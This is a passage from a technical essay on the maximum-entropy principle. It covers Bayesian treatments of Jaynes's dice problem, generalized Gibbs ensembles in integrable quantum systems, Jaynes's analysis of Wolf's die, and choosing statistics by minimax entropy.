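In Caticha's view, maximum entropy gives no answer when the analyst has only raw data. A sample gives the average of every function of the observations, so the analyst has no reason to prefer one constraint to another, and the method has no constraint to start from. Caticha allows an exception when the question is about a particular $f(x)$, because the expected value of $f$ must then be relevant. The analyst still has to decide case by case whether that is enough or whether the expected value of $f^2$ is needed too.

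### Bayesian answers to the dice problem

An analyst can also solve Jaynes's problem without constraining any probabilities. Van Enk treats the die as having six unknown chances, starts with a flat prior over all possible sets of chances, and conditions on the report that a very large number of tosses averaged 4.5.

| Face | Maximum entropy | Bayesian answer | Standard deviation of the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
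| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.262 | 0.146 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.342 | 0.196 |

Van Enk thinks it somewhat futile to argue over which column is more reasonable when the uncertainties are this large. He acknowledges that the uncertainties do not matter for a single bet. They do matter for two, because the probability of two sixes in a row is 0.342² + 0.196² = 0.155, whereas 0.342² alone is 0.117. Jaynes admitted that his solution could not supply the probability of a pair.

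The two methods differ more visibly when the average is 3.5. Maximum entropy gives a fair die. The Bayesian answer, which Uffink found first, is 0.141 for faces 1 and 6, 0.166 for 2 and 5, and 0.193 for 3 and 4. A three-sided die with an average of 2 shows why. Its probabilities must be $(t,\,1-2t,\,t)$, with $t$ between 0 and 1/2. Under a flat prior the mean of $t$ is 1/4, so the middle face gets 1/2.

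Even with an unlimited number of tosses, the Bayesian answer does not agree with Jaynes's counting argument, because it uses a flat prior. If face $k$ comes up $M_k$ times in $N$ tosses, the number of sequences with those counts is $N!/(M_1!\cdots M_6!)$. Under the flat prior, each such sequence has probability $5!\,M_1!\cdots M_6!/(N+5)!$. The factorials of the counts cancel when these are multiplied, so every set of counts is equally probable and high-entropy frequencies lose the advantage they had in the counting argument.

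A different prior recovers the maximum-entropy answer. If the prior density of a set of chances $c$ is proportional to $e^{L H(c)}$, then $L=0$ gives the flat prior, and as $L$ grows the answer for a very long record approaches the maximum-entropy one. The maximum-entropy answer corresponds to a strong prior belief that the die is close to fair, which a long enough record still overrides. In *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, Porta Mana (2009) compared the maximum-entropy and Bayesian answers numerically for a collection of simple dice problems, using several Bayesian procedures and priors. Because the Bayesian answer depends on the prior, there is no single Bayesian answer that can show the maximum-entropy method to be right or wrong.

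### Constraints as data

Constraints often come from other people's statements, and the choice of statement is itself evidence. Jaeger, in *Constraints as Data*, imagines overhearing two strangers discuss a mayoral election. One says that Jones got at least 45% of the votes, the other says that Smith got at least 5%, and both agree that nobody else stood. Smith's share is therefore between 5% and 55%, and maximum entropy gives Smith 50% because an even split lies within that range.

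Jaeger thinks a share of about 10% for Smith is more plausible. The strangers may have heard a count of half the votes, in which Jones had 45% of the total vote and Smith had 5%. If the candidates had tied, the strangers would have been unlikely to hear such lopsided bounds. Maximum entropy uses only the range that the bounds permit and ignores the evidence in how the bounds arose.

Jaeger instead proposes choosing the distribution that makes the observed constraints most probable. This requires a model of how people come to state constraints, which is rarely available. He assumes that this process works the same way whatever the true distribution is, so changing the true odds shifts the stated bounds correspondingly. In the election example, any rule that respects this shift and treats the candidates alike must put Smith's log-odds midway between the log-odds of 5% and 55%, which gives a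 probability of 20%.

For three or more states, Jaeger proves that his rule converges on the true distribution as independent constraints accumulate. This holds even if his specific model of where the constraints come from is wrong, provided the real process has the same shift property and some symmetry. The rule can also handle contradictory constraints, because it allows some of them to be false. The result does not guarantee accuracy with only a few constraints, and Jaeger leaves open which rule is best.

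### When the usual rule is right

There is a setting in which the maximum-entropy distribution follows from ordinary probability theory. Suppose that $N$ independent draws come from a known distribution $m$ over $n$ states. The probability that their frequencies equal a particular possible set $q$ lies between

$$(N+1)^{-n}e^{-N D(q\|m)} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-N D(q\|m)}.$$

There are at most $(N+1)^n$ possible sets of frequencies, a number that grows much more slowly than the exponentials shrink. The probability that the frequencies fall in some well-behaved collection $E$ therefore depends, to leading order, on the member of $E$ closest to $m$:

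$$\frac{1}{N}\log P(\text{frequencies in }E)\;\to\;-\min_{q\in E}D(q\,\|\,m).$$

This is Sanov's theorem. Let $E$ be the set of distributions with a required average, and let $p^*$ be the one with the smallest divergence $D^*$ from $m$. Frequencies in $E$ outside a small neighbourhood of $p^*$ have a divergence of at least $D^*+\delta$ for some positive $\delta$. The ratio of their total probability to that of the frequencies close to $p^*$ is at most about $(N+1)^{2n}e^{-N\delta/2}$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. For large $N$, the frequencies are therefore almost certainly close to $p^*$ given the average, and the distribution of any single draw from the sample is also close to $p^*$. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) describes this conditional limit theorem as the precise link between Bayesian updating and maximum entropy.

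The theorem assumes that $m$ is known, that the draws are independent, and that the analyst learns nothing about the sample except its average. If a die averages 4.5, the first assumption is doubtful. With a fair die, $D^*$ is about 0.178 nats, so the chance that 100 tosses average 4.5 or more is below one in 50 million. Most people who saw such a result would conclude that the die was loaded, so they would no longer know $m$.

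The theorem also concerns draws already in the sample, whereas Jaynes asked about the next toss. If the die is known to be fair and the tosses are independent, the probability of a six is about 0.347 for a toss picked at random from the 100, but still 1/6 for the next toss. The record can inform a prediction about the next toss only if the chances are uncertain, and then the prior over those chances affects the answer.

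A gas in a sealed box fits the theorem much better. The reference measure comes from physics, the number of molecules is enormous, and the question is usually about a molecule already in the box, whose energy is part of the measured total.

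## Taking constraints from physical knowledge

Physicists can justify constraining the energy of a gas without appealing to entropy. Collisions pass energy from one molecule to another, but the total in a sealed box stays constant, so a value measured today will still be correct tomorrow. Most other statistics do not stay constant. Van Enk points out, for example, that a single collision would change the sum of the fourth powers of the molecules' momenta.

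For example, suppose a molecule with momentum (2, 0) strikes an identical molecule at rest, and the two leave with momenta (1, 1) and (1, −1). The sum of the squared momenta, which is proportional to the energy, is 4 before and after the collision, but the sum of the fourth powers of their magnitudes falls from 16 to 8. The old value of the fourth-power sum would help only someone who could follow every collision and calculate the new value.

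Jaynes's die problem has no conserved quantity, because nothing passes from one toss to the next. This is one reason the choice of statistic for a die looks so arbitrary.

### How a large environment produces the exponential form

Conservation also helps to explain the exponential form. Shalizi gives the derivation in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*. Divide an isolated body into a small part, the system, and the rest, the environment. Let $E$ be the total energy and $\varepsilon(x)$ the energy of the system in state $x$, which leaves $E-\varepsilon(x)$ for the environment. Boltzmann's postulate gives equal probability to all states of the whole body with energy $E$. The probability of $x$ is therefore proportional to the volume $V$ of environment states that have the remaining energy:

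$$p(x)\;\propto\;V\big(E-\varepsilon(x)\big)=e^{S(E-\varepsilon(x))},\qquad S=\log V.$$

Now expand the exponent in powers of $\varepsilon$:

$$S(E-\varepsilon)=S(E)-\varepsilon\,S'(E)+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2S''(E)-\dots$$

The first term is the same for every $x$. If the system is small enough for the squared and later terms to be negligible, then

$$p(x)\;\propto\;e^{-\beta\varepsilon(x)},\qquad \beta=S'(E).$$

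Physicists call $\beta$ the inverse temperature. Shalizi warns that the approximation sits inside an exponential, so it can be loose unless the system really is small. For example, an environment of $N$ free particles has a volume of states proportional to $E^{3N/2-1}$. Under the exponential formula, a system state with energy $2/\beta$ is 0.135 times as probable as one with zero energy. The exact ratio is 0.078 for $N=4$, 0.116 for $N=10$ and 0.134 for $N=100$.

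In this derivation, the environment fixes the multiplier, and the system's average energy follows from it. The derivation does not require setting an expected value equal to a sample average, so Uffink's objection to that rule does not apply.

The derivation requires the energy to be conserved and also extensive, which means that the total is the sum of the parts. The fourth powers of the momenta add up across a gas, but their total changes, so there is no fixed amount to share between system and environment. The square of the total energy is conserved in an isolated body, but it is not extensive. Since $(E_1+E_2)^2$ is not $E_1^2+E_2^2$, knowing the system's share does not determine what remains for the environment.

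The derivation also relies on weak coupling, because it leaves the interaction energy between system and environment out of the total. With short-range forces, only molecules near the boundary interact across it. A cube of liquid with 1,000 molecules along each edge has about 0.6% of its molecules on the surface, so the omission hardly matters. In a star cluster, however, gravity acts between every pair of stars, so the energies of the parts do not add up to the energy of the whole.

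The same steps apply to other extensive quantities that the system and its environment exchange while the total stays fixed. Exchanging volume adds a multiplier related to pressure, and exchanging particles adds one for each kind of molecule.

Fixing the total energy exactly makes calculations for the whole body awkward. Gibbs fixed only its expected value and maximised the entropy, which gives an exponential distribution for the whole body as well. The two treatments nearly agree for a large body because the number of states rises steeply with energy while the exponential factor falls, so their product has a narrow peak. For $10^{23}$ particles, the relative width of the peak is about $1/\sqrt{10^{23}}$, or three parts in a trillion. Van Enk notes that a six-sided die, with only five independent probabilities, has no such sharp peak.

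### Reproducible results as evidence of missing constraints

An experimenter who constrains the energy may have overlooked another quantity that should also be constrained, and Jaynes's argument about reproducibility provides a way to check. A result that comes out the same every time can depend only on what the preparation of the sample fixed, so a maximum-entropy model that includes all of that should predict the result. If the model confidently predicts something else, and the modeller has counted the states correctly, then the preparation fixed another quantity that should be added to the constraints.

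Spin-echo experiments show that a model may need constraints on a system's past as well as its present. A radio pulse first makes the magnetic moments of many nuclei point the same way. They then rotate at slightly different rates until they point in all directions and the sample's magnetisation vanishes. The sample now has the same energy and magnetisation as one that was never magnetised. But a second pulse reverses the spreading, and the magnetisation always returns briefly as an echo. A model that constrains only the present energy and magnetisation predicts no echo. To predict it, the modeller must include the earlier magnetisation and follow how the moments have rotated since.

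A useful constraint need not be a conserved quantity. Van Enk says the old sum of fourth powers would still be informative to anyone who could track the collisions. Conserved quantities are convenient because they can be used without tracking the collisions.

### Gases that keep more than their energy

In one dimension, two identical hard particles swap momenta when they collide. Collisions therefore leave the set of momenta in the gas unchanged, so the sum of any power of the momenta, including the fourth, is conserved, just like the energy. A model that constrains only the energy predicts a bell-shaped distribution of momenta, which the gas may never reach.

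Kinoshita, Wenger and Weiss saw something similar at Penn State University in 2006, with ultracold atoms that could move only along a line. The atoms' momentum distribution started with two separate peaks, which had not merged into a single bell curve after many oscillations. The result was reproducible and the usual ensemble did not predict it, so by Jaynes's argument some constraint was missing.

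Physicists call systems with this many conserved quantities integrable. In 2007, Rigol, Dunjko and colleagues, in *Relaxation in a Completely Integrable Many-Body Quantum System*, conjectured that the usual recipe still works for them if every integral of motion becomes a constraint. They called the result the generalized Gibbs ensemble:

$$\hat\rho=\frac1Z\exp\Big(-\sum_m\lambda_m\hat I_m\Big).$$

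Here $\hat\rho$ is the density matrix, the quantum counterpart of a probability distribution, and the $\hat I_m$ are the conserved quantities. The initial state determines their averages. If the system conserves only its energy, particle number and momentum, the formula reduces to the ordinary ensemble.

They tested the conjecture by simulating bosons on a computer, using a row of sites that can each hold at most one particle. A mathematical transformation turns these bosons into non-interacting fermions, and the occupation of each fermion momentum mode is conserved. There are as many modes as sites. Each mode holds zero or one particle, so a mode with average occupation $f$ must have the multiplier $\log\frac{1-f}{f}$. For example, an average occupation of 0.2 gives a multiplier of $\log 4\approx1.39$.

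In the first test, 30 bosons expanded from a box of 150 sites into one of 600. Their momentum distribution became steady, and the generalized ensemble matched it almost exactly, whereas the ordinary ensemble did not. The generalized ensemble also matched the results for initial boxes of other sizes, from 30 sites to 600. In the second test, the bosons started in a potential that repeated every four sites, which gave their momentum distribution four peaks. The peaks were still distinct after a very long run, as the generalized ensemble predicted.

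The constraint values were the occupations of the fermion modes in the initial state, while the prediction concerned the momenta of the bosons after relaxation. These are different quantities and the prediction could have failed, so this success is not circular in its use of data.

*Generalized Thermalization in an Integrable Lattice System* (2010) proposes that energy eigenstates (states of definite energy) with similar values of all the conserved quantities also have similar values of the observables that experimenters measure. Further details of the initial state would therefore make little difference to those observables.

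Langen and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental Observation of a Generalized Gibbs Ensemble*, tested the idea with a one-dimensional gas of ultracold atoms, measuring correlations up to the tenth order. According to *Does an isolated quantum system relax?* (2015), a single temperature cannot explain why points at equal distances on either side of the gas's centre were more strongly correlated than other pairs of separated points. Some waves in the gas have equal values at mirror-image points and others have opposite values, so a correlation between those points remains if the first kind is more strongly excited. A model that gave each wave its own temperature agreed very well with the measurements.

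How much the agreement proves depends on how experimenters obtained those temperatures. If they fit them to the simplest correlations in the relaxed gas, a match with those correlations only checks the fit. Higher-order correlations can still differ from the predictions, so it was worth measuring so many.

### Constraining every conserved quantity

Rigol and colleagues needed 600 constraints, far fewer than were available. Thirty particles on 600 sites have about $4\times10^{50}$ energy eigenstates, and in an isolated system the probability of each one never changes. Each probability could also have served as a constraint, because it is the average of a conserved quantity, the projector onto that eigenstate, which equals 1 in that state and 0 in the others.

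Suppose we constrain them all. If $|c_n|^2$ is the initial probability of eigenstate $n$, the maximum-entropy answer is

$$\hat\rho=\sum_n|c_n|^2\,|n\rangle\langle n|.$$

Constraining the probability of every energy eigenstate is the quantum version of constraining the frequency of every face of a die. If no two eigenstates have the same energy, it gives the correct long-run average of every observable. But it does so for any isolated system and any initial state, using one number per eigenstate, copied from the initial state. It omits only the phases, which average out over time.

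The rule "constrain whatever is conserved" therefore needs a restriction, as do theories of abstraction that appeal to conserved information. The environment derivation suggests one. If the system is a short stretch of a long chain and the environment is the rest, a conserved quantity that is a sum of terms, each involving only a few neighbouring sites, divides into a part for the stretch, a part for the rest and a small contribution from the boundaries. The exponential form then follows as it did for energy. A projector onto a state of the whole chain does not divide in this way, so the derivation does not apply to it.

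In the lattice gas, the occupation of a single momentum mode involves every pair of sites, but Rigol and colleagues show that a certain combination of occupations is a sum of terms that each span at most three neighbouring sites. Physicists call conserved sums of this kind local charges. Constraining all the occupations therefore also constrains these charges.

Average occupations are not always sufficient constraints. In *Quenches in a quasi-disordered integrable lattice system*, Gramsch and Rigol (2012) studied the same kind of gas in an irregular potential and suddenly changed the potential's strength. The generalized ensemble described the relaxed gas when the particles could spread through the lattice, but it did not correctly predict the momentum distribution when the potential localised them.

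A plausible explanation is that products of occupations matter there. The long-run density at each site depends only on the average occupations, but the bosons' momentum distribution also depends on how often two or more modes are occupied together. Those products are also conserved, but the generalized ensemble doesn't constrain them, so it treats the modes as independent. With 600 modes, constraining every pair would add 179,700 constraints, and going up to products of all the modes' occupations would bring back the projectors.

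For some systems, such details provably disappear. Monnai, Morodome and Yuasa (2019), in *Relaxation to Gaussian Generalized Gibbs Ensembles in Quadratic Bosonic Systems*, prove that an infinitely large system of free bosons relaxes to a Gaussian ensemble under certain physical conditions, even if its initial state was not Gaussian. Averages and pair correlations fully determine a Gaussian ensemble, so any more complicated structure in the initial state is lost. The paper proves the same for an oscillator coupled to large reservoirs of bosons.

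### The missing charges of the XXZ chain

The locality rule proved problematic for the XXZ spin chain, a row of quantum magnets that interact with their neighbours with a different strength along one axis than along the other two. The chain is integrable, and physicists had long known an infinite series of local charges for it. In 2014 two groups tested those charges as constraints.

In *Quenching the Anisotropic Heisenberg Chain*, Wouters and colleagues used a separate method, the quench action, to calculate exactly the steady state of a chain whose spins initially pointed alternately up and down. A generalized Gibbs ensemble built from all the known local charges gave a different state and wrong values for physical observables. In *Correlations after Quantum Quenches in the XXZ Spin Chain*, Pozsgay and colleagues simulated chains that started either in this alternating pattern or with neighbouring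 spins bound in pairs. The correlations between nearby spins differed significantly from the ensemble's predictions and agreed with those of the quench action.

Ilievski and colleagues corrected the ensemble a year later in *Complete Generalized Gibbs Ensembles in an Interacting Theory* (2015) by adding newly discovered quasi-local charges, whose terms can span any number of sites but weaken exponentially with length. The enlarged ensemble reproduced the exact steady state for the alternating pattern.

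The new charges were added after the failure, when the correct answer was already known. They were not simply fitted to that answer, because they follow from the chain's equations of motion, and anyone can check that they are conserved without knowing the steady state. The failure did change what "local" meant. The original list of charges looked complete, and only an independent calculation showed that it was not.

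### Wolf's die

In the mid-nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf threw a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded every result. In *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?*, Jaynes (1978) used the white die's results to show how an analyst might find physical constraints in a long record.

The white die was not fair. A fair die would have shown each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of 53, but there were 3,932 sixes and only 2,841 fours. Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. It is typically about 5 for a fair die, and here it is 271. *Wolf's Dice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a Bayesian comparison and finds the counts about $10^{50}$ times more probable under a model that treats every set of face probabilities as equally likely in advance than under a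 fair die. One reader objects that no real die is perfectly fair, so the more useful question is what was wrong with this one.

Jaynes took a constraint from the way dice are made. Makers hollow out the spots, so the six loses the most material and the one, on the opposite side, loses the least. This moves the centre of mass away from the six, which then lands uppermost more often. If the effect is proportional to the difference in spots between opposite faces, the statistic to constrain is the number of spots, which averages 3.598 in Wolf's record. Jaynes's earlier die problem used the same statistic, but here there is a physical reason for it.

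The second defect is that one pair of opposite faces may be slightly too far apart. A machinist can easily cut a bar with a square cross-section, but cutting its length to match its width exactly is harder. The die will land less often on the faces that are too far apart, which Jaynes took to be 3 and 4. The statistic for this defect is 1 for faces 1, 2, 5 and 6 and −2 for faces 3 and 4. Its average in the record is 0.139, compared with an expected value of zero for a fair die.

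With both constraints, the multipliers are 0.0317 for the spots and 0.0718 for the axis. The model's expected counts are far closer to Wolf's counts than a fair die's expected counts are.

| Face | Observed | Fair die | Both constraints | Observed minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,287 | −41 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,393 | +56 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 2,823 | +74 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 2,915 | −74 |
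| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,731 | −96 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,852 | +80 |

With both constraints, chi-squared falls from 271 to 9.4. Most of that drop comes from the axis constraint, which on its own lowers chi-squared to 72. Constraining the spots alone lowers it only to 199.

### The entropy concentration test

The remaining 9.4 could be chance or a sign of a third defect. Jaynes found a way to judge it from entropies. By the entropy identity, the gap $\Delta H=H(p)-H(q)$ between the model $p$ and the observed frequencies $q$ is the divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$. When $q$ is close to $p$,

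$$\Delta H=D(q\,\|\,p)\approx\frac12\sum_i\frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

Multiplying by $2N$ turns the right-hand side into chi-squared, so $2N\Delta H\approx\chi^2$. In *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, Jaynes (1979) recalls noticing this by accident while checking an old computer program, when he saw that $N\Delta H$ was half of chi-squared in every case.

The chi-squared distribution that Loukas and Chung use for $2N\Delta H$ follows from the counting argument. The number of sequences with frequencies $q$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-N\Delta H}$, and near the maximum $\Delta H$ is quadratic in the differences $q_i-p_i$, so those differences follow a bell curve. The chi-squared distribution's number of degrees of freedom, $k$, is the number of independent directions in which the differences can vary. For 95% of the sequences that meet the constraints, the entropy gap $\Delta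 H$ is below the distribution's 95% point divided by $2N$.

| Constraints, besides normalisation | $k$ | Chi-squared | $2N\Delta H$ | 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 271 | 271 | 11.1 |
| Spots | 4 | 199 | 205 | 9.5 |
| Axis | 4 | 72 | 72 | 9.5 |
| Spots and axis | 3 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 7.8 |

With both constraints, the observed frequencies have only 0.00023 nats less entropy than the model. This gap is still somewhat outside the usual range for 20,000 throws, since 95% of the sequences that meet both constraints would be within 0.00020 nats. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one in Wolf's record about 2.5% of the time.

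The right number of degrees of freedom here is three, because the analyst has used the record to set two averages. Jaynes originally argued for five, and in 1979 he admitted that he had put the argument together hastily and that it bothered him. The choice changes the conclusion, because with five degrees of freedom a value of 9.4 or more turns up 9.5% of the time, and few analysts would then look for a third defect.

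The test uses only frequencies, so it would not detect whether sixes tended to follow fives. Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, proves a stronger result that also covers the order of throws. If a property of the whole sequence is extremely unlikely under independent throws from the maximum-entropy distribution, it is also very rare among the sequences that meet the constraints, because conditioning on $k$ constrained averages can raise its probability by at most a factor that grows like $N^{k/2}$. A persistent pattern in the order of Wolf's throws would therefore be evidence against the model, even if all six frequencies fitted perfectly.

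Grünwald also gives an example of how much concentration depends on the list of constraints. A die is known to average 4.5 spots, and we then learn that fours and fives each come up half the time. The average is still 4.5, but the maximum entropy drops from 1.614 nats to 0.693. Over 100 tosses, this reduces the number of sequences that meet the constraint by a factor of roughly $e^{92}$. The new constraint rules out nearly all of the sequences that had seemed typical, and the theorem applies equally to the rest.

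### Defects proposed after the throws

Jaynes proposed his two defects with Wolf's record in front of him. How far they are independent of it differs between the two.

Anyone who knows how makers hollow out the spots could have predicted, before the first throw, that the die would favour high numbers. But the argument about machining implies only that one axis will differ from the other two, and Jaynes needed the recorded throws to see which. Threes and fours together came up 5,738 times, against 7,178 for ones and sixes and 7,084 for twos and fives. The same argument would have explained the result if either of the other pairs had stood out instead.

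The axis hypothesis could still have failed after Jaynes chose the axis. A die that is imperfect along only one axis should give equal totals for the other two pairs of opposite faces, apart from the small effect of the spots. Those totals differ by 94, which is less than one standard deviation, so the hypothesis passes this test.

The spots explain the data less well. If their effect is proportional to the difference in spots, the excess of sixes over ones should be the largest, with that of fives over twos about three-fifths as large and that of fours over threes about a fifth as large. After allowing for the axis, the model predicts excesses of 565, 339 and 91, but the observed excesses were 686, 186 and −56. Fours were rarer than threes, which the hollowed spots cannot explain. Almost all of the remaining misfit comes from these three comparisons.

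The residuals also suggest a third defect. Faces 2, 3 and 6 came up more often than the model predicts, and faces 1, 4 and 5 less often. On an ordinary die, the first three meet at one corner and the other three at the opposite corner. A chip missing where 2, 3 and 6 meet would move the centre of mass towards the opposite corner and make those three faces come up more often. Constraining the difference in frequency between the two groups reduces chi-squared from 9.4 to about 0.4, with two degrees of freedom left.

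The fit is excellent, and a chip is as believable as the other two defects, but the idea of a chip came from the residuals. A die has eight corners, and opposite corners give the same statistic with its sign reversed, so an analyst who finds a chip plausible has four statistics to choose from. If the leftover misfit had pointed in a random direction, one of the four would have accounted for this much of it about one time in twelve. The two degrees of freedom don't account for that choice, and a penalty for added constraints could account for it only if the analyst said how many alternatives there were.

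Physical knowledge narrowed Jaynes's choice of constraints for the die but did not settle it. For the XXZ chain, however, a calculation from the chain's equations can confirm the quasi-local charges. The equivalent check for the die would be to examine it, using calipers to see whether the faces with three and four spots were further apart than the other opposite pairs, and a magnifying glass to see whether a corner was missing.

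## Choosing statistics by lowest entropy

An analyst can measure a die with calipers but has no comparable check for a photograph of fur or a recording of ten thousand neurons. In those cases, the analyst has a full record and a long list of averages that could serve as constraints. Under the minimax entropy principle, the analyst fits the maximum-entropy model for every permitted set of these statistics and keeps the set whose model has the lowest entropy.

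Two groups published the idea in 1997. *Minimax Entropy Principle and Its Application to Texture Modeling* (Zhu, Wu and Mumford, 1997) named it and used it to model images of textures. Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty had circulated the same criterion in *Inducing Features of Random Fields* (1995), two years before the paper appeared in a journal. They applied it to English spelling and called the method feature induction.

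### Why lower entropy means a closer model

Let $q$ be the distribution that produced the data, and let $p_S$ be the maximum-entropy model that matches the averages under $q$ of a set $S$ of statistics. By the entropy identity, with a uniform reference measure, $D(q\,\|\,p_S)=H(p_S)-H(q)$. Since $H(q)$ is the same for every $S$, the model with the lowest entropy is also the closest to the truth, and the best set is

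$$S^*=\arg\min_{S}\;\Big\{\max_{p\,\text{ matching }S}H(p)\Big\}.$$

For each candidate set of statistics, the modeller finds the maximum-entropy distribution that matches their averages, which avoids assuming anything beyond those averages. The modeller then chooses the set whose maximum-entropy distribution has the lowest entropy, because it leaves the least uncertainty. For the loaded die, this means choosing the frequency of six over the mean.

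Lower entropy indicates a better model only when the models being compared match their own constraints. For example, a model in which a die always shows six has zero entropy but is infinitely far from a die that shows six half the time.

In *Minimax entropy*, Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule from data compression. An ideal code based on a model $p$ uses $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits for state $x$. When $p$ is a maximum-entropy model that matches its constraints, the average code length equals the entropy of $p$, so the model with the lowest entropy compresses the data best.

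Choosing statistics by lowest entropy assumes that the analyst knows the true averages. With sample averages, adding a statistic can only lower the fitted entropy, even if the statistic captures only noise. The principle can therefore compare sets of the same size, but choosing the size requires a separate rule. Zhu and colleagues subtracted an allowance for sampling error from the reduction in entropy due to each statistic, and description-length penalties serve a similar purpose.

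### Three spins

Carcamo and colleagues illustrate the principle with three variables, or spins, that each equal $+1$ or $-1$. The true distribution over the eight states is

$$P(x)\;\propto\;\exp(3x_1x_2-2x_2x_3+x_1x_3).$$

The candidate statistics are the three products $x_1x_2$, $x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_3$, whose true averages are 0.968, −0.765 and −0.734.

Suppose the model constrains only $x_1x_2$, whose average is 0.968. The first two spins then agree with probability 0.984. Everything else stays uniform, so the entropy is one bit for $x_1$, one for $x_3$ and 0.118 for whether $x_2$ agrees with $x_1$, a total of 2.118 bits. The entropies for the other sets are as follows.

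| Averages constrained | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from the truth (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.000 | 1.363 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 2.118 | 0.481 |
| $x_2x_3$ | 2.522 | 0.885 |
| $x_1x_3$ | 2.566 | 0.929 |
| $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_3$ | 1.640 | 0.003 |
| $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ | 1.684 | 0.047 |
| $x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_3$ | 2.088 | 0.451 |
| All three | 1.637 | 0 |

The best single statistic is $x_1x_2$, and the best pair adds $x_2x_3$. That pair makes the third product, $x_1x_3$, nearly redundant. Given the first two averages, the model predicts $0.968\times(-0.765)=-0.741$ for the average of $x_1x_3$, and the true value is −0.734. Constraining $x_1x_3$ alone lowers the entropy by 0.434 bits, but constraining it after the other two lowers it by only 0.003 bits. A standard test would need about a thousand observations to have an even chance of detecting a difference this small.

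A statistic's multiplier depends on the other statistics in the model, and even its sign may misrepresent how two parts of a system interact. In the true distribution, $x_1x_3$ has a multiplier of $+1$, which favours agreement between spins 1 and 3. Yet these spins usually disagree, because spin 1 tends to match spin 2 and spin 2 tends to oppose spin 3. A model that constrains only $x_1x_3$ therefore gives it a multiplier of −0.94.

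The example is also easier than most real problems. Carcamo and colleagues built the true distribution from the same three products they used as candidates, so the list of candidates was already complete.

### Searching a long list

Three candidates make only eight sets. A brain scan divided into 100 regions has 4,950 pairs of regions, and there are about $10^{697}$ ways to choose a tenth of them. Both groups in the 1990s therefore used a greedy search, which adds one statistic at a time:

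1. Start from the reference measure with no constraints.
2. For each remaining candidate, calculate how much adding it would lower the entropy.
3. Add the candidate with the largest gain and refit all the multipliers.
4. Repeat until the gains become negligible or the model reaches a set size.

For the brain scan, this means comparing about 2.3 million models.

Refitting every multiplier for every candidate in step 2 is slow, so Della Pietra and colleagues adjust only the new multiplier and hold the others fixed. For a yes-or-no statistic, the gain is then simple to calculate. If the statistic has frequency $a$ in the data and $b$ in the current model, the gain is

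$$a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

This shortcut can underestimate how much a candidate statistic would lower the entropy. When the loaded die's model already constrains the mean, the shortcut estimates that adding the frequency of six would lower the entropy by 0.049 nats, but refitting both multipliers would give a reduction of 0.116 nats.

In the spelling experiment, the basic statistics recorded whether a position held a particular character or a type of character, such as a digit. Others marked the beginning, end and length of a word. The search could also extend any string it had already chosen by one neighbouring character. The starting model made all strings of a given length equally probable. The search first added the presence of a lower-case letter, with a multiplier of 1.944, which makes such a letter about seven times as probable as it would otherwise be. It then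 added pairs of adjacent lower-case letters, followed by the letter e. After about a thousand additions, random samples from the model included "was", "there" and "homes", along with word-like strings such as "reloverated".

The sixth addition was the asterisk. The vocabulary kept only the 100,000 most common spellings and replaced every other word with three asterisks, so asterisks were frequent in the file. Choosing by lowest entropy picks out regularities in the data whatever their cause, so it was correct to add the asterisk, which improved the model's fit but gives no information about English.

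### What the greedy search guarantees

If no candidate has any gain, the current model already matches every candidate's average, so no combination of candidates could improve it. A greedy search therefore cannot stop at zero gain while a better set is available.

That reassurance is weaker when the list grows during the search, as it did for spelling. For example, suppose two fair coins always land the same way up. Each shows heads half the time, as the uniform distribution predicts, so neither coin's frequency of heads has any gain. The informative statistic is "both heads", but it joins the list only after the model includes one of the single-coin statistics, so a search that stops at zero gain would never reach it.

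For one important family of problems, the greedy search finds the best answer. Suppose the variables take two values, the model constrains all their individual averages, and the candidates are correlations between pairs. If the chosen pairs form a tree, meaning a network without loops, the total reduction in entropy is the sum of the mutual information in the pairs:

$$H(p_{\text{ind}})-H(p_{\text{tree}})=\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{tree}}I(x_i;x_j).$$

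Here $p_{\text{ind}}$ is the model that treats the variables as independent, and $I(x_i;x_j)$ is the information, in bits, that each variable carries about the other. For the three spins, the two largest values are 0.882 and 0.478, which add up to the 1.360 bits that the best pair removes. Finding the best tree is a standard problem in computer science, and adding the most informative available connection at each step solves it exactly.

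Carcamo and colleagues give a weaker guarantee that applies more broadly. If a statistic's gain never grows as others are added to the model (a property called submodularity), the greedy set removes at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the entropy that the best set of the same size would remove. They leave open when this condition holds.

A greedy search can miss the best set of statistics. Suppose the readings of two thermometers in one room normally have a correlation of 0.9, while a third thermometer elsewhere is unrelated to them. The reference measure is the normal distribution that describes their usual readings. Because this measure isn't uniform, a set's value is the model's divergence from it. This month, the first thermometer averaged 0.1 standard deviations above its usual value, the second 0.1 below, and the third 0.2 above. Alone, each of the first two averages has a value of 0.005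 nats, and the third has a value of 0.02. The first two together have a value of 0.1 nats, because thermometers that usually agree have moved apart. A greedy search for two statistics picks the third thermometer's average and then one of the others, for a total of 0.025 nats, a quarter of the best pair's value.

### Brains described by a few correlations

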